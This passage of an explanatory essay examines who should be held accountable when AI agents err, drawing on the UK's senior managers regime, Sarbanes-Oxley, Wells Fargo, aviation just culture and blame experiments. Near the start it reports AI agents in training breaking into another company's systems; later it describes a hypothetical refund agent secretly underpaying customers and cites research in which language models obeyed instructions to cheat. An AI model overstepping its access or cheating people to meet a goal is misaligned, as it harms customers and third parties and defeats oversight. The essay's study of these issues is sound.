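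It is less clear that naming her would have prevented the breach, or that she would have found it in June. OpenAI discovered it while reviewing training incidents, after its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an American AI company. An executive cannot report a breach she doesn't know about, but a regulator could ask whether she should have known, and OpenAI's later changes would be relevant to that. Kwon told the committee that the company now monitors models in real time during training and gets an alarm if they use the internet in ways they shouldn't. It had alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. Those measures were evidently possible by October, but a regulator would still have to prove that a competent executive would have had them in place in June.

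Australia could address the slow notification by requiring companies to report incidents, without naming a responsible person. The government is considering this, and Kwon said OpenAI would support it. Naming an executive would also be useful if a company reported late or gave false information. The Online Safety Act uses named executives in roughly this way. But OpenAI is American, so Australia would need a practical way to enforce the duty against an executive who may never go there.

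### Extending personal accountability

Many chatbots fall outside Britain's Online Safety Act because users talk only to the chatbot, which neither searches several websites or databases nor generates pornography. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, lets the government close this loophole by extending existing duties to "AI services", according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026). Ofcom is preparing for that possibility and for other new legislation, according to its head of online safety (Griffiths, in *Making life safer online*).

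If ministers also extended the rules on information notices, Ofcom could require an AI company to name a senior manager. This would still be much narrower than an SMCR for AI. The power is meant for illegal AI-generated content and for AI services that people use to commit or facilitate certain serious crimes, so it would not cover a refund agent that underpaid customers by mistake.

The Crime and Policing Act also creates personal criminal liability for failing to comply with an Ofcom decision about intimate images. When the government proposed this, Henrietta Ronson, a partner at the law firm Corker Binning, thought it would probably make companies comply faster because it put the burden on people with operational control. But she warned that many of the decision makers are outside the UK, according to New Law Journal's *Making tech execs criminally liable* (2026). The same problem would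 arise with AI developers, many of which are American. A law could require them to name somebody based in Britain, but that person might have no control over how engineers in San Francisco test an agent.

Companies that only use agents are easier to reach, since their managers are more often in the country where the harm happens. Noon, who advises boards on AI governance, argues that accountability by name is already spreading beyond finance. He expects a regulator or court to look for whoever raised the risk, whoever oversaw the department, and whoever reviewed and signed off the output. Such a search could easily stop at the reviewer, which is a good reason to name an executive beforehand.

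Extending the SMCR itself to every such company would be difficult. The online shop has no regulator comparable to the FCA or the PRA, and approving an executive at every shop, warehouse and estate agency that uses an AI agent would need an enormous bureaucracy. Meanwhile, the UK government is trying to halve the regime's burden on financial firms.

A lighter version could use a register like Australia's. The shop would record an owner for each agent that can spend money or make important decisions about people, and the law could require the owner to control that agent's budget, staffing and permissions. Nobody would need to approve the owner in advance, and an investigator would ask for the register only after something had gone wrong. A business with five employees could be exempt, since everyone there already knows who is in charge.

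Even then, lawmakers would have to decide what she could be penalised for. The UK's duty of responsibility applies only if the firm has broken a rule, and banks have hundreds of pages of rules to follow. If the shop's agent refunded £25 instead of £40, the shop would owe the customer £15, but it might not have broken any rule about supervising an AI agent.

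## Does senior accountability keep frontline reviewers from being blamed?

Even if the law required every organisation that uses AI agents to name an executive who could be penalised for failing to control them, reviewers would not automatically be safer. They could still be blamed, and the executive would have a new reason to collect evidence that someone else was supposed to catch the mistake.

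### How blame still reaches a reviewer

Say a reviewer at the imaginary bank approves a refund of £4,000 instead of £40. The head of customer operations is the agent's accountable owner, but the reviewer must still follow the Conduct Rules. Her employer is the main threat to her. It has her name on the approval and can discipline or dismiss her without asking a regulator.

Dismissing the reviewer might even help the executive, because regulators consider how quickly a senior manager responded once she knew of a problem, and a dismissal is quick and easy to document. It wouldn't fix anything, since the next reviewer would also have 63 seconds per refund. A competent investigator would notice that, but most mistakes never lead to an investigation.

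A disciplinary record can also follow the reviewer to her next job. When a British financial firm fills a senior management or certified role, it must ask the candidate's employers from the previous six years for references. Those employers must disclose any disciplinary action they took over a breach of the Conduct Rules. Mortgage advisers hold certified roles, so a formal warning over the £4,000 refund could hurt the reviewer's chances of becoming one five years later.

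The executive can also protect herself by asking for more signatures. Suppose she adds five boxes to the refund screen, such as "I have compared this refund with the bank's rules", which reviewers must tick before approving. At three seconds per box, that leaves 48 seconds to review the refund itself. The head of customer operations now has 6,000 signed assurances a day to show a regulator. A reviewer who ticks a box without making the comparison has made a false statement, so missing an error now looks like dishonesty.

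### Sub-certification under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

American companies have been collecting assurances of this kind for more than 20 years. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Section 302 told the Securities and Exchange Commission to require a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify personally that its quarterly and annual reports are accurate and complete and that the controls behind them work.

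A chief executive can't check every figure herself, so many companies have subordinates sign statements about their own parts of the accounts before she signs for the whole. The law does not require this practice, called sub-certification, as Compliance Week pointed out, but it spread quickly. A year after the Act, over two-thirds of 555 corporate finance officials surveyed had to certify the information they provided, according to IAS Plus' *Companies requiring "subcertifications" of financial information* (2003).

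In a late-2025 survey of 102 companies, reported in EY's *Optimizing your sub-certification process for resilience and disruption* (2026), 92% routinely collected sub-certifications every quarter. A quarter of the companies collected them from more than 50 people, compared with 19% in a similar survey of about 100 companies summarised by Morrison (2018) in *Benchmarking*. The two groups of companies may differ, so this is only weak evidence that companies are asking more people to sign.

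Most of the people who sign are fairly senior. In the EY survey, 71% of companies collected signatures from top executives other than the chief executive and chief financial officer, and 66% from senior vice presidents. Half collected them from the people who run particular financial controls, but only 9% from managers as a group. The practice has therefore spread responsibility among executives and specialists more than it has shifted responsibility to clerks. An executive accountable for an AI agent would find it easier to shift responsibility to frontline reviewers, because those reviewers already click a button for every refund.

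Many of the companies told EY that sub-certification had rarely or never identified a concern. That could mean the accounts were sound, or that people signed without checking carefully. About 44% of the companies had no formal way of preparing people to sign, and only 3% required regular training. Around a third had no formal process for examining concerns. But one company said sub-certification could prompt useful conversations and corrections to draft reports, even when nobody raised a formal concern.

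Lawyers saw early on that executives might rely too much on subordinates' signatures. Stephen Poss, quoted by Compliance Week, said that some chief executives and finance chiefs thought a stack of sub-certifications was all they needed before signing. FindLaw's *Please Sign Here* warned that responsibility could shift to someone else or become unclear, and that junior managers' signatures were no substitute for diligence. A subordinate who knows that her boss has certified something false may also feel that reporting it is no longer up to her.

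British regulators would probably agree about diligence. The PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, after he relied on a supplier's written assurance without asking about the gaps in it. The head of customer operations would have a similar problem if she relied on 6,000 ticks a day without ever checking whether reviewers could do the work they were ticking off. But her failure to check only affects whether a regulator penalises her, and the bank could still use the ticks to dismiss the reviewer.

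### Wells Fargo's false accounts

Wells Fargo, a large American bank, fired thousands of junior employees before regulators took action against anyone senior. Branch staff had incentives to sell more products and could be fired if they didn't, and some opened accounts in customers' names without permission. According to American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*, various executives knew about this from the early 2000s, and the bank fired 5,300 employees for sales misconduct over five years.

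The scandal became national news in September 2016, when the bank received $190 million in penalties. Its chief executive, John Stumpf, resigned. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, announced its first cases against former executives in January 2020. It took action against 11 of them in total, and the last case ended in late 2025. The table shows what happened to seven of them, and the other four settled.

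| Former executive | Job | Result |
|---|---|---|
| John Stumpf | Chief executive | $17.5 million penalty and a lifetime ban from banking |
| Carrie Tolstedt | Head of retail banking | $17 million penalty and a lifetime ban; in a separate criminal case, three years' probation, including six months' home confinement |
| James Strother | General counsel | $3.5 million penalty |
| Michael Loughlin | Chief risk officer | $1.25 million penalty |
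| David Julian | Chief auditor | OCC ordered $7 million; settled for $100,000 |
| Paul McLinko | Executive audit director | OCC ordered $1.5 million; settled for $50,000 |
| Claudia Russ Anderson | Risk officer for retail banking | OCC ordered $10 million and a ban; settled for no payment and no ban |

The penalties totaled more than $43 million, according to the OCC (2025). Tolstedt was the only executive to face prison, Banking Dive reported, but she avoided it. She had pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination, not to creating false accounts.

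Julian, McLinko and Russ Anderson did much better by fighting their cases. According to RegReport's *Pair of Wells Fargo auditors reaches settlement with regulator* (2025), the OCC proposed penalties of $2 million for Julian and $500,000 for McLinko in 2020, then at least tripled both in its final decisions of January 2025. Three months later, after both had appealed, the OCC accepted less than 2% of the combined penalties. It was still defending Russ Anderson's $10 million penalty in court in July 2025 but had dropped the penalty by October, according to Law360's *Claudia Russ Anderson v. OCC* (2025). She may work at a bank again if she gives its president or chief executive a copy of her settlement, although she says she has retired.

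It is hard to tell how much blame these three deserved. The OCC maintains that all its cases were justified. Russ Anderson's lawyers say the case against her never had merit. Chris McNeil, the retired judge who had recommended the penalties, suspected the OCC expected to lose on appeal. He also thought the fired branch staff would find the auditors' settlements "laughable".

The fired employees are an imperfect comparison for refund reviewers, because opening an account without the customer's permission is dishonest and missing an error is not. But executives should have realized from 5,300 dismissals that something was wrong with the sales targets. Russ Anderson argues that the number was small for a bank with 6,000 branches, and it works out to about one dismissal per branch every six years. However, American Banker reports that executives had taken steps that reduced the number of offenders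 the bank identified. The OCC also accused Russ Anderson of having information about the dismissals deleted from a memo to a board committee, and she denied its allegations.

A regime like the SMCR might have helped somewhat, because a Statement of Responsibilities for each executive would have made it easier to establish who was in charge of sales targets and who was supposed to challenge them. It would have done little to stop branch employees from being punished first. A bank can fire a branch employee as soon as it finds a false account, while a regulator has to build a case against an executive who has good lawyers. Wells Fargo's insurance paid for the defence of Russ Anderson and the two auditors, which probably cost many tens of millions of dollars. Even in Britain, the PRA took five years to fine Abarca, although he didn't fight the case to the end.

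Employers can also punish executives without waiting for a regulator. The OCC said Russ Anderson had lost millions of dollars in pay. Timothy Sloan, who left as Wells Fargo's chief executive in 2019, accused the bank of wrongfully withholding about $34 million from him, almost twice what Stumpf paid the OCC. The bank won that case in October 2026 (Hill, 2026, *Wells Fargo Beats Ex-CEO's $34M Back-Pay Lawsuit*). A board can therefore avoid the delay if it is willing to act against its own chief executive.

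### Who gets blamed for a delegated decision

Part of the problem is that people tend to blame whoever made the final decision. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) measured this with real money in *Shifting the Blame*. They put students in Zurich into groups of four, each with a decider, a deputy and two recipients. Each group had 20 points to share. A fair split gave everyone five points, while an unfair one gave the decider and the deputy nine each and the recipients one each.

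The decider could choose a split or hand the choice to the deputy, who then had to make it. Afterwards one recipient, picked at random, could spend a point to take up to seven points from the other players. The recipients specified in advance how they would punish each possible outcome. In another version, the decider could hand the choice to a computerised die, which had a 40% chance of choosing the unfair split.

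| Version of the game | What chose the unfair split | Points taken from the decider | Points taken from the deputy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider may delegate to the deputy | The decider | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Decider may delegate to the deputy | The deputy | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| Decider may delegate to a die | The decider | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| Decider may delegate to a die | The die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Handing the choice to a deputy cut the decider's average punishment for an unfair split by more than two-thirds, and most of the blame went to the deputy. The deciders seem to have expected this, as 56% delegated when recipients could punish them, compared with 17% when recipients couldn't punish anyone. Delegating was also the most profitable option, averaging 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. When other students played the game ten times, recipients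 didn't become harder on deciders who delegated, and deciders delegated more often in the later rounds.

The die is the closest thing in the experiment to an automated system. Deciders who used it avoided only about a third of the punishment they would have received for choosing the unfair split themselves. If the same were true of AI agents, an executive who let an agent pay refunds alone would keep most of the blame for its mistakes, but she could avoid most of it by having a reviewer approve the refunds. That would give her a selfish reason to employ reviewers even if they caught no mistakes.

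This is a big extrapolation. The deputy had a free choice, understood it perfectly and earned more from the unfair split, whereas a reviewer has a minute to decide and gains nothing from a wrong refund. People who knew that might be more lenient with her. An AI agent also differs from a die because somebody built it, tested it and decided to use it. An experiment that divided blame between a reviewer, an executive and an AI agent would be a much better guide.

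Delegation can also backfire. In an experiment that Garofalo and Rott report in *Shifting Blame?*, some deciders had a spokesperson announce their unfair decisions. Recipients then punished both the decider and the spokesperson more, which Garofalo and Rott attribute to how the spokespeople delivered the message. A reviewer is somewhere between a deputy, who makes the decision, and a spokesperson, who only announces it.

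Bartling and Fischbacher also proposed measuring each person's responsibility for an unfair outcome by how much their own action raised its probability. This measure predicted punishment better than theories based on unequal outcomes or unkind intentions.

Suppose that reviewers would miss 10% of the agent's wrong refunds if they had ten minutes per refund, but 90% if they had 63 seconds. These figures are invented. If people expect the bank to allow ten minutes, the executive's decision to allow 63 seconds raises the probability that each wrong refund will be paid from 10% to 90%. The reviewer's approval then raises it to 100%. The executive is responsible for eight-ninths of the increase and the reviewer for one-ninth.

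The result depends heavily on what people consider normal. If everyone considers 63 seconds normal, the executive hasn't raised the probability, and the whole increase from 90% to 100% is attributed to the reviewer. A rule about how much time reviewers need could therefore change who gets blamed, even before anyone enforces it, by changing what people consider normal.

### Just culture in aviation

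Aviation makes a senior executive responsible while explicitly protecting frontline staff. Every airline must appoint an accountable manager with the authority to ensure that it can pay for its operations and carry them out safely. A principle called just culture protects frontline staff from punishment for honest mistakes that are reasonable given their training and experience, but not for gross negligence or wilful violations.

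The European Union put this into law in *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014*, and the UK kept an amended version after leaving the EU. The regulation is meant to encourage people to report safety problems. Serious accidents often follow smaller incidents, and a pilot or engineer who expects to lose her job over an incident is unlikely to report it.

Article 16 of the UK version protects both the person who makes a report and anyone named in it. Their employer may not treat them worse because of what the reporter disclosed, and nobody may use the report against them in disciplinary proceedings. If the regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, learns of an accidental breach of the law only through a report, it must not start proceedings over that breach. Every aviation organisation must also consult staff representatives and write internal rules for applying just culture. Employees can complain to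 the regulator if their employer ignores these protections.

None of this applies to wilful misconduct, or to anyone who causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety through "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" and a profound failure to take plainly necessary care. Criminal law still applies, so a prosecutor could charge a pilot even when her airline isn't allowed to discipline her.

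The protection's biggest limitation for refund reviewers is that it depends on a report. An airline that learns about a mistake only because an engineer reported it can't use her report against her. A bank wouldn't need the reviewer to report anything, because its software records every approval. If Parliament copied Article 16 into banking law word for word, a reviewer would have some protection if she reported the £4,000 refund herself, but might have none if her manager found it in the records.

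There is better evidence that just culture increases reporting than that it improves safety. The usual example is Denmark, where a 2001 law introduced confidential, non-punitive reporting. Reports to the country's air traffic control company reportedly rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. That suggests fear had kept people quiet, although a new duty to report may explain some of the increase. It doesn't show that Danish flights became safer. Fatal accidents are so rare, and depend on so many other things, that the effect of one reporting law would be hard to detect.

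A bank might benefit more directly from better reporting. Records may show that a reviewer approved a refund in eight seconds, but not that her screen had frozen, that the agent's explanation was misleading or that her supervisor had told her to clear the queue before lunch. She would be more likely to mention these things if doing so didn't incriminate her.

### The person in the driving seat

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* protects the human operator more directly, without requiring a report. In a vehicle that the government has authorised to drive itself, the person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge" while the self-driving feature is on. She commits no offence arising from the way the car drives, so she would not be guilty of dangerous driving if it ran a red light.

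She still has some duties. The immunity doesn't cover offences relating to her own condition or qualifications, such as being drunk or unlicensed. It also excludes unpaid tolls and some parking offences once she has left the car. She loses the immunity if she tampers with the car to use the feature where it isn't authorised.

The most important exception concerns handovers. The car may issue a "transition demand", which tells her to take control within a certain period. Once that period ends, she is liable for the driving again. Madeleine Elish criticised a similar arrangement for aircraft autopilots. The Automated Vehicles Act is fairer to the human in several ways:

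- the demand must be noticeable to anyone who might legally be in the seat, including people with disabilities;
- the period must be long enough for her to prepare and take control;
- the car must keep driving safely until the period ends;
- the car must deal safely with the situation if she doesn't respond.

If the car fails the last of these requirements and that leads to an offence, she keeps her immunity even though she didn't take over. In criminal proceedings she normally has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the transition period hadn't ended. But if she relies on the car's failure to deal safely with her lack of response, she only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

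The Act moves responsibility for the driving to a company, and every authorised vehicle must have one as its "authorised self-driving entity". The company has general responsibility for making sure the car can still drive itself safely and legally. A public register will show the company responsible for each car, and the government can suspend an authorisation if a car commits a traffic offence. Companies may also have to nominate an individual to be responsible for the information they give the government. That individual isn't responsible for how the car drives, so the duty is closer to the Online Safety Act's named manager than to the SMCR.

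British drivers can't rely on any of this yet. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* became law in May 2024, but by June 2026 the government still hadn't brought the authorisation scheme into force, and there can be no user-in-charge without it.

The Act would not have helped Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in the Tempe crash, even if it had applied in Arizona. It protects people who no longer need to monitor the car. Under its definition, a car travels autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately, and Uber had hired Vasquez to do that.

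A refund reviewer is in the same position as Vasquez because the bank pays her to watch the agent. The bank can't relieve her of all responsibility, because it would then have little reason to employ her. It can let the agent pay small refunds without approval, so that no reviewer is involved. For larger refunds, she needs a protection closer to just culture, which assumes that people are supposed to be careful and will sometimes fail.

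### A similar rule for reviewers

A law or a bank's own policy could combine parts of both. It might look like this:

- The bank may not discipline a reviewer for failing to catch an agent's mistake unless it can show that she had enough time, information and training to catch it, and could have refused the request without being penalised for slow work.
- The protection applies however the bank discovers the mistake, including from its own records, and it covers agency staff.
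- It doesn't cover a reviewer who knew that an approval was wrong, or who showed serious disregard for an obvious risk.
- If nobody reviews a proposed payment in time, the agent does not make it.
- The bank may not mention a protected mistake in a reference.
- The accountable owner decides how much time and information reviewers get. She can't rely on their signatures as evidence of reasonable steps unless she has tested whether they catch mistakes.

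The burden of proof is on the bank because it has the records. A dismissed reviewer has no access to the bank's systems, whereas a user-in-charge can presumably use her car's data to prove what it was doing.

"Enough time" is the hardest part to define. One solution is to plant wrong refunds and see how many a typical reviewer catches. If four out of five reviewers miss a £4,000 refund that should have been £40, the bank can't easily argue that a competent reviewer would have noticed it. Similarly, most testers in Anthropic's experiment let a dangerous command through, so it would have been unreasonable to call any one of them careless. But a whole team could be lazy, so the bank should be allowed to show that the same reviewers can catch the error in ten minutes and missed it through lack of effort.

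A reviewer who skims refunds because 300 customers are waiting would be protected. Another reviewer has only 40 large refunds to check, with ten minutes for each, but approves them all in the first five minutes to watch television. That is probably serious disregard of an obvious risk, and the bank could dismiss her. No version of the rule should protect a reviewer who approves a bogus refund for her cousin.

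Some reviewers may be less careful if they have less to fear, but fear doesn't help much when the job is impossible, and the rule would still allow the bank to retrain a reviewer or move her to other work. A bigger risk is that banks would get around the rule. A manager could dismiss a reviewer for "poor performance" without mentioning the refund, or end an outsourcing contract and leave the supplier to dismiss her. Aviation partly addresses this by letting staff report breaches of just culture to the regulator and forbidding employers from punishing them for it.

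The rule also couldn't prevent colleagues or journalists from blaming a reviewer, which is the kind of blame Elish wrote about. Aviation reduces this risk by limiting who learns the names of the people involved in an incident. The Civil Aviation Authority keeps personal details out of its national incident database, and organisations may reveal them to other staff only when an investigation absolutely requires it. The bank could leave reviewers' names out of its incident reports and still name the accountable owner.

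## Does personal accountability make executives take more care?

Naming an executive is meant to protect reviewers and to give the executive a reason to be careful. The head of customer operations at the imaginary bank should oversee the refund agent more carefully if she could lose money or her career over its failures. Economic theory supports this but also predicts that she may put most of her effort into paperwork. Surveys and interviews suggest that executives under these regimes behave differently, but it is much less clear whether fewer customers are harmed.

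### Why fining the bank may not be enough

A bank that has to pay for the harm it causes already has a reason to prevent it, and a fall in its share price adds to the cost. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory sanctions and reputational damage in financial markets*, studied how the share prices of British firms reacted when regulators announced penalties. On average, shareholders lost nine times the amount of the fine.

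The head of customer operations bears very little of this. If she owns 0.01% of the bank's shares, she loses £9,000. The bank can give her more to lose by threatening her bonus or job. If that threat were large enough, regulators might not need to penalise her.

In *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment Given the Existence of Corporate Liability?*, Polinsky and Shavell (1993) explain why holding a firm liable may not be enough to make its employees take care. The firm's harshest punishment is usually dismissal, which matters little to an employee who can find a similar job elsewhere. The firm could sue her, but few people own enough to pay for a disaster at a bank. She may therefore have far less to lose than the harm she can do. In such cases, Polinsky and Shavell see a role for the state, which can add penalties that an employer can't impose, including prison.

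The bank may also prefer not to look too hard for problems. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, point out that a firm is often in the best position to detect wrongdoing by its own staff. But if it must pay in full for whatever comes to light, looking can increase what it pays. Suppose the bank recalculates a sample of refunds and discovers a mistake that has affected thousands of customers. It has to compensate them, and perhaps pay a fine, for a mistake that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. One solution is to reduce the penalty for firms that monitor their staff and report what they find.

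The same problem arises for an executive, because planting errors to test the reviewers can produce evidence against her. A regulator that wants her to run the test has to treat her better if she runs it and fixes the problem than if she never finds out.

Some evidence suggests that legal action against firms doesn't make them careful. Bangor University's *Stricter oversight needed as financial misconduct drives risk-taking in banking* (2025) describes research that linked enforcement actions and class-action lawsuits against American banks to more risk-taking, especially at banks that had faced several actions. Larger and more independent boards often weakened the link, but even strong boards could struggle to restrain a bank with a powerful chief executive. The research suggests that many banks stay reckless despite penalties, but it doesn't show that penalties cause recklessness, because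 reckless banks presumably attract more lawsuits.

### A simple model of what she has to lose

The executive's expected personal loss in a given year is the chance that the agent causes serious harm, multiplied by the chance that a regulator then penalises her, multiplied by what the penalty would cost her. Suppose the penalty is a ban that costs her ten years' pay at £300,000 a year, or £3 million. The figures below are illustrative. "Paperwork" means policies, minutes and signed assurances that make her look diligent but don't change what the agent does.

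| What she does | Chance of serious harm | Chance of a penalty after harm | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 5% | £15,000 |
| Paperwork alone | 10% | 1% | £3,000 |
| Paperwork and real controls | 4% | 1% | £1,200 |

Paperwork alone saves her £12,000 a year but doesn't help customers. Adding real controls more than halves the risk to customers but saves her only another £1,800, so about 87% of her total saving comes from the paperwork.

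The paperwork also makes real controls less valuable to her. Without it, building the controls would have cut her expected loss from £15,000 to £6,000, a saving of £9,000. Once she has protected herself with documents, the same controls save her only a fifth as much. This illustrates the box-ticking objection that a rule meant to make her careful can instead lead her to focus on producing records.

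Suppose serious harm would cost the bank £20 million. Controls that cut the annual chance of harm from 10% to 4% would be worth £1.2 million a year to the bank, but only £1,800 to the executive who decides whether to adopt them. If the controls would put her department over budget and reduce her bonus by £4,000, she would be better off financially without them.

The 5% chance of a penalty may be too high. According to the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption's *Power Without Responsibility* (2024), the FCA fined individuals in 13% of the cases in which it fined firms between 2013 and 2022. If the bank were fined for two in five serious failures, an individual would be fined in about 5% of serious failures, and that individual might well not be the executive in question. The £3 million is also too high, because bans for poor oversight are very rare. If the penalty were the size of Carlos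 Abarca's £81,620 fine over TSB's failed IT migration, an executive who did nothing would have an expected loss of about £408 a year.

### What would make real controls worth her while

Harsher punishment is the obvious remedy, but it works less well than one might expect. The table compares it with two other changes.

| What she does | Original figures | Penalties three times as likely | Paperwork gives no protection without real controls | Original figures plus a yearly chance of inspection |
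|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £15,000 | £45,000 | £15,000 | £25,000 |
| Paperwork alone | £3,000 | £9,000 | £15,000 | £13,000 |
| Paperwork and real controls | £1,200 | £3,600 | £1,200 | £1,200 |
| What she saves by adding real controls to paperwork | £1,800 | £5,400 | £13,800 | £11,800 |

If penalties become three times as likely, every figure triples, including the reward for paperwork, which still provides 87% of her gain. But the controls are now worthwhile for her, because they save her £5,400 and cost her £4,000 in bonus. Larger fines would have the same effect.

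Personal accountability works much better if investigators give no credit for documents that have no real controls behind them, because executives then can't protect themselves with paperwork alone. The PRA took roughly this approach with Abarca, using his signed assurance about a supplier as evidence against him. This approach requires investigators who can tell whether a control works, for example by asking what share of planted errors the reviewers caught and what the executive did about the result.

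The last column adds a small penalty that can apply even if nobody is harmed. Each year, the bank's internal auditors have a 10% chance of testing the refund agent, and if its controls don't work, the executive loses £100,000 of her bonus. The penalty is a thirtieth of the £3 million, but it makes real controls more than six times as valuable to her because paperwork can't help her pass the test.

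Banks already cut pay when things go wrong. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious risk events after which they reduced somebody's variable pay, according to the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). The PRA could not confirm that the SMCR had any additional effect on these pay cuts, because the PRA's pay rules were older than the regime. Firms formally disciplined senior managers much less often. In the regime's first four and a half years, they reported disciplining senior managers for breaking the Conduct Rules in 16 cases, compared with 104 for certified staff.

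The model leaves out reasons for taking care other than the risk of a penalty. An investigation can damage a career even if it ends without one, and many executives would be ashamed to run a department that cheated its customers. In interviews for *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (2025), the lack of enforcement appeared to matter little except as a signal. If so, executives are responding to something besides the odds of a fine, perhaps just to seeing their own name next to a responsibility. That effect may still fade if no one ever faces consequences. The PRA noted in 2020 that the initial nervousness about the regime had already declined as people got used to it.

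### Judging how she decided

Psychologists have studied what people do when they know they will have to justify themselves. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* and concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think harder. It works best when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to someone who:

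- has views they don't know;
- wants them to be accurate;
- is reasonably well informed;
- has a legitimate reason to ask;
- cares about how they decided and not only about the result.

People who already know the views of those they answer to tend to adopt them instead of working out their own. People who learn they will be held accountable only after committing to a decision tend to look for reasons it was right. Holding people accountable only for results can make this worse, because someone who has backed a failing project needs it to succeed and may put more money into it. Holding them accountable for how they decide tends to make them weigh the alternatives more evenly.

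The UK regime does fairly well by these standards, because the reasonable-steps test is about process. But a regulator usually applies the test only after a bad result, so an executive could easily conclude that results count most. If the regulator also asked regularly about agents that are working well, executives would be more likely to believe that process matters.

The research also suggests that the bank should name the owner before it chooses the agent. An executive who persuades the board to buy an agent, and learns six months later that she is accountable for it, has a reason to defend the purchase. She might, for instance, dismiss a rise in complaints as teething trouble.

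It is less clear how much guidance regulators should give executives. Some firms told the PRA that unclear expectations about documents had made people more risk-averse. Others worried that more guidance would discourage senior managers from using their own judgement. Lerner and Tetlock's review supports the second concern, since an executive who knows what the regulator wants to see may produce that and stop thinking. A regulator could instead publish the questions it will ask, such as how long it would take to notice a faulty update, but not the answers.

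### Giving an agent a goal

An AI agent gives executives a new way to avoid knowing how they get their results. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this with more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, people reported a die roll and earned more for higher numbers, so they could make money by lying.

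When participants reported the die rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. Among those who delegated the reporting to a machine, about 75% were honest if they had to write explicit rules for it, such as "if the die shows 3, report 6". Only 12% to 16% were honest if they just had to set a goal on a scale from accuracy to profit, which let them ask for more profit without telling the machine to lie.

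In other experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a person or a large language model. They didn't always ask the models to cheat more than they asked people to, but the models were far more likely than people to obey an instruction to cheat fully. Adding specific prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

Suppose the head of customer operations tells the refund agent to cut the cost of refunds by 10%. The agent finds that customers rarely challenge small underpayments, so it starts making them. She never asked for this and may be shocked when it comes out. If the bank's records show only that she approved the agent, she can blame the agent's method. If they also show the goal she set and the warnings she received about that goal, an investigator can ask why she expected costs to fall without anyone being underpaid.

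The participants were playing for small sums, and no regulator could end their careers. Köbis and colleagues didn't test whether a named owner would set more honest goals than an anonymous one. That experiment would be easy to run with the same die, and it would test the case for accountable owners more directly than most existing research does.

### What British executives report

In early 2020, the PRA ran the largest survey of the regime's effects. It wrote to 140 banks and insurers, and 120 replied. Among the senior managers who answered, 94% believed the regime had meaningfully improved behaviour across the industry. Asked about their own working practices and those of their immediate colleagues, 83% reported a positive change and 14% reported none. Firms also described specific improvements, and 94% said the regime had improved handovers between executives.

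Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the sample covered less than 10% of about 1,500 regulated institutions, but 120 well-chosen firms can represent 1,500 reasonably well. A more serious weakness is that the PRA put the questions for senior managers to the one at each firm who was responsible for overseeing the regime's introduction. These managers were assessing their own projects, and the regulator collecting their answers could penalise them. The PRA acknowledged that a regulator should be cautious when it surveys the firms it regulates.

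The most useful figure in the PRA's evaluation is probably from a survey of staff, who have less reason to flatter senior managers. The Banking Standards Board, an industry body, asked employees of its member firms whether senior leaders took responsibility, especially if things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016, the year the regime began, to 66% in 2019, though a third still didn't agree. The survey had expanded to more employees by then, so some of the increase may be due to who was answering.

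Interviews give a similar picture, but with more complaints. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, spent over a year collecting evidence from more than 25 institutions and almost 60 senior managers for *SMCR evolution and reform*. According to Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*, the report found a real change in culture and more caution about risk, but less evidence of change below senior managers. Refund reviewers' daily work may therefore stay the same even if the person at the top feels more responsible.

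Interviewees told academic researchers about more conscientious decisions and clearer records of them (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024). Some of them also described a "cover your back" mentality, in which managers called in lawyers or avoided risks. Clearer records are consistent with both accounts, because an executive who thinks harder about a decision will probably write down her reasons, and so will one who is only preparing her defence.

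Hickman (2023) concluded in *Reforming Bank Culture* that the regime was sound in principle but falling short in practice. *The senior managers and certification regime in financial firms* warns that firms may rely too heavily on tick-box measurements and mistake compliance with the regime for a good culture.

In 2026 the PRA wrote that the regime is widely regarded as having made firms safer and sounder. But HM Treasury concluded, after ten years' experience, that several of the legal requirements do not further improve governance or conduct. If executives put too much effort into paperwork, the Treasury's plans to loosen the rules on certification and documents are sensible, provided that supervisors then spend more of their time checking the actual controls.

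### Separating the regime from everything else

None of this evidence compares executives under the regime with similar executives outside it. After the financial crisis, governments also changed how much capital banks had to hold, how banks paid their staff and how severely regulators punished misconduct. Any of these changes could have made executives more careful.

Diaz Rainey and Ormosi (2018) made a more rigorous attempt to measure deterrence in British finance. They borrowed a method from ecology that estimates the size of an animal population from how often the same animals are caught again. Applied to firms, it helps to show whether a fall in the number of offenders caught means that regulators are missing more of them or that fewer firms are offending. Comparing Britain with Australia between 2002 and 2016, they found no significant change in detection after the crisis, but some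 signs of better deterrence. The SMCR started only in March 2016, however, so it can't be responsible for much of the improvement. The study shows why a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the regime's effect.

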